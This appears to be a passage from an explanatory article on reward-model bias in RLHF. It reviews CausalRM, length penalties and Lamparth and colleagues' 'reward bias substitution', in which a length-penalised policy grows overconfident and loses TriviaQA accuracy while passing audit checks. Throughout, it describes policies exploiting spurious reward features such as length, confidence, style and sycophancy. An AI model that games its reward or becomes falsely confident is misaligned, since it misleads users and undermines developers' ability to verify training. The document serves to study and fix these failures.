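$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\omega|y|}{\beta}\Big),$$

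where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $\omega$ at 0.001 and $\beta$ at 0.1, an extra 100 tokens multiply a response's odds by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The price is the same whether those tokens are padding or a warning that the reader needs.

*ODIN* (2024) instead trains the reward model to produce separate outputs for length and quality, and trains the policy only on the quality output. Yang and colleagues point out that such methods require someone to name the unwanted feature beforehand, and that it is hard to anticipate everything a policy might exploit.

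Their own method, CausalRM, is meant to work without naming specific features. It splits $h$, the vector from which a reward model computes its score, into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. A penalty discourages unnecessary information in the causal part. Another network is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while the split is trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct $h$, so the model cannot simply discard information.

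On mathematics, the team compared four reward models by their accuracy on pairs of solutions and by the share of problems that a policy trained on them solved:

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Policy's answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

CausalRM did best on both measures. As in Razin and colleagues' experiment, test accuracy was a poor predictor of training results. InfoRM scored less than two points below the standard model on pairs, but the policy trained with it solved 20 percentage points fewer problems than the standard model's policy.

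For dialogue, the policy trained with CausalRM won 54.8 per cent of comparisons with the one trained with the standard reward model on the main test sets, lost 12.1 per cent and tied the rest. Qwen3-Max, which judged these comparisons, belongs to the same model family as the policies, so human readers might have found a smaller difference. On SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, all four reward models scored between 50 and 54 per cent, with CausalRM slightly below the standard model.

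### Does CausalRM find causes?

To test the effect of a known bias, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred responses in the dialogue training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30 per cent of each. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2 per cent, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6 per cent.

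If they added the phrase to each response independently, only one response had it in 42 per cent of test pairs. A model that always chose that response, and kept the standard model's usual accuracy on the other pairs, would score about 62 per cent. The standard model had evidently learned to rely almost completely on the phrase.

It is less clear why CausalRM did not. In the altered training data, the phrase appears only in the preferred response 16 times as often as it appears only in the rejected one, so it predicts the label very well. CausalRM's training removes information that predicts preferences from the non-causal part, so it should push the phrase into the causal part, where the score can use it. The result is encouraging, but nothing in the objective could distinguish a cause of people's choices from a feature that merely correlates with them. The test also used a fixed phrase,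 which is much easier to isolate than agreement with a user's mistaken belief.

Another weakness in the evidence on length is that the test used only preferred solutions, so it mostly compared answers to different problems. Score differences between problems do not affect training. In this test, the average CausalRM score hardly varied between short and long solutions, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups, whereas the other models tended to score longer solutions lower.

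### A length penalty with side effects

Even a fix that removes the bias it targets can make a policy worse in another way, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and did four training runs at each setting.

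| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA, questions answered in free text | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the area under the curve. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes.

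The trial does not show how the length penalty made the policy more confident. The team thinks that once longer answers score lower, training pushes the policy towards other ways of raising its reward, and the reward model favours confident answers. But a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" also adds tokens, so a length penalty would remove hedges even if the reward model scored confident and hedged answers equally. Applying the same penalty with a reward model corrected for its bias against hedging would distinguish these explanations. If confidence still rose, the length of the hedges would be enough to explain it.

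It is also unclear whether the penalty removed a bias. On some prompts, it may have strengthened an existing bias against long answers. Fein and colleagues had found that recent Skywork reward models scored long correct answers too low on mathematics, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to how the developers curated length in the training data. At the highest setting, an answer 25 tokens longer than its rival had to score two points higher before the penalty to tie with it, so some of the lost accuracy may come from too strong a penalty.

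These results come from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. They show that the problem can occur, but they are little evidence of how often it does, or of whether a larger model that knows more facts would lose as many on TriviaQA. No human readers judged whether the shorter responses were better overall.

### Where a fix is checked

Lamparth and colleagues argue that ordinary tests miss such failures because the responses developers use to check a repair differ from those the policy writes. The responses used for checking, known in their paper as the audit distribution, usually come from a benchmark or preference dataset.

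In the simplest repair, a developer fits the reward model's scores on the audit data as a weighted sum of features plus a remainder, then subtracts the unwanted feature's term from the scores. Refitting the corrected scores on the same data must give that feature a weight of exactly zero, so the repair passes this check however the policy later behaves.

To judge a repair properly, one compares the policy trained on the original score with the policy trained on the repaired one. The outcome depends on whether the true reward rose and whether another spurious feature changed:

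| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO trial counts as harmful substitution when TriviaQA accuracy is used as the measure of true reward. The outcome can also depend on whose judgements are in the audit data. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Findeis and colleagues in which a rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58.0 per cent of the relevant human choices in one dataset and 40.8 per cent in another. A developer who removed the first dataset's preference for neutrality would be correcting in the wrong direction for the people in the second.

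### Why no audit score is enough

According to the paper's main theorem, no score computed on the audit data alone can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every audited response.

The proof needs only three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and usefulness. The true reward is usefulness. The reward model adds all three together, and the repair removes length. Under the starting policy, each feature follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Multiplying such a distribution by $\exp(r/\beta)$, for a reward with feature weights $c$, shifts the features' averages by

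$$\frac{\Sigma c}{\beta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations between features. Setting the weight on length from 1 to 0 therefore changes the average of every other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. Four starting policies with different correlations give four outcomes, shown here for a $\beta$ of 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with usefulness | Change in confidence | Change in usefulness | Outcome |
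|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in their starting policy. They use the same reward model, repair, true reward and audit data, so every audit score must also be the same across rows.

A companion theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on responses from both trained policies. This is nearly true by definition, since the same quantities define the outcomes, but the theorem is useful in practice as a guide to what developers should report.

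### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on audit data that do not come from the starting policy. If they did, a developer who knew $\beta$ could estimate the result of training by weighting each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely produces. The theorem therefore rules out tests that ignore the starting policy, as the standard benchmarks do, but not tests that need little compute and use that policy's own samples. It proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

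The comparison also holds $\beta$ fixed, which can make a useful repair look harmful. In the third row of the table, removing length lowers average usefulness from 1.1 to 1.0. But it also shrinks the total reward, so the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy falls from 2.1 to 1.0. If the developer then lowered $\beta$ until the divergence was back at 2.1, usefulness would rise to 1.45. The theorem still holds, because with a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.1, usefulness falls from 1.70 to 1.64 even at equal divergence. But a developer who sees a decline after a repair should check the scale of the rewards before abandoning the repair. The paper recommends reporting that scale and offers a version of the repair that preserves it on the audit data.

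The definition of substitution covers more than cases where the policy finds another error to exploit. In the three-feature example, the change in confidence does not depend on how much, or whether, the reward model favours confidence. Some cases of substitution are therefore side effects of writing differently, and improving the rest of the reward model would not prevent them.

### Published repairs

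Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough to establish success as they defined it. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the policy but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

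Many of these repairs may work, despite the missing evidence. The team did re-test two of them, the length correction by Huang and colleagues and the probe-based repair by Fein and colleagues, using best-of-n sampling with five reward models. Some members of the team had published one of the two repairs themselves. The length correction worked on pooled responses but not among responses to the same prompt, as Fein and colleagues had also found. After the correction, all five reward models favoured longer answers to the same mathematics problem, and the link between score and length was stronger than before in the four newer models. In one case, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points. The probe-based repair still improved results for four of the five reward models.

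Correlated features do not always lead to substitution. The researchers studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty might encourage endorsement. In the GRPO trial, however, the penalty caused no significant change in how often the policy gave in to a user's challenge. The two tests measure different kinds of sycophancy, but the comparison suggests that substitution needs to be tested for rather than inferred from a correlation.

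### What checking costs

The paper recommends testing a repaired reward model with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, using at least two starting policies from different model families. It also recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and estimating the true reward with a judge independent of the reward model.

Best-of-n is the cheaper option because the original and repaired reward models can choose from the same samples. A test with 800 prompts and 64 responses to each would require 51,200 responses per starting policy. People would then compare at most 800 pairs, roughly enough to detect a true preference of 55 to 45. A company that trains reward models can afford this, but choosing the best of 64 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 3.2, so the test can miss problems that appear later in training.

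Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. The paper's procedure reports substitution if any feature changes by more than its margin of error, with no correction for the number of features. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, and if the features are independent, a harmless repair would trigger a false alarm 14 per cent of the time with three features and 64 per cent with 20. The researchers prefer false alarms to missed problems, but a developer with a long list of features would need larger samples or a stricter threshold.

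### Why style is the hard case

Features of style tend to occur together. Responses with bulleted lists often have headings, bold text and a closing summary. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each of five such features, and any two have a correlation of 0.5 in the starting policy. By the formula above, training raises the average of each feature by $1+4\times 0.5=3$ at a $\beta$ of 1. If a repair removes the points for lists, their average still rises by 2, because rewarding the other four features also makes lists more common. With 20 such features, the same repair would reduce the increase in lists only from 10.5 to 9.5.

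Removing all of these biases at once would solve this problem if the features they favour had nothing to do with quality. But a list helps someone following a recipe, and a longer condolence letter may be longer because it contains a memory. Treating the whole feature as an error also removes what readers liked about it. One test is to apply the correction at several strengths. If a partial correction gives better responses than none, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

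The taxonomy handles such features poorly because it classes each one as either spurious or relevant, and generally counts a partly informative feature as relevant. A policy that starts adding warmth to every reply after a length repair might pass the check, because warmth is sometimes desirable. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their method underreports substitution in these cases. They also note that passing shows only that the features on the list did not change. Any such check would have missed the goblins in ChatGPT until someone added creature words to the list.
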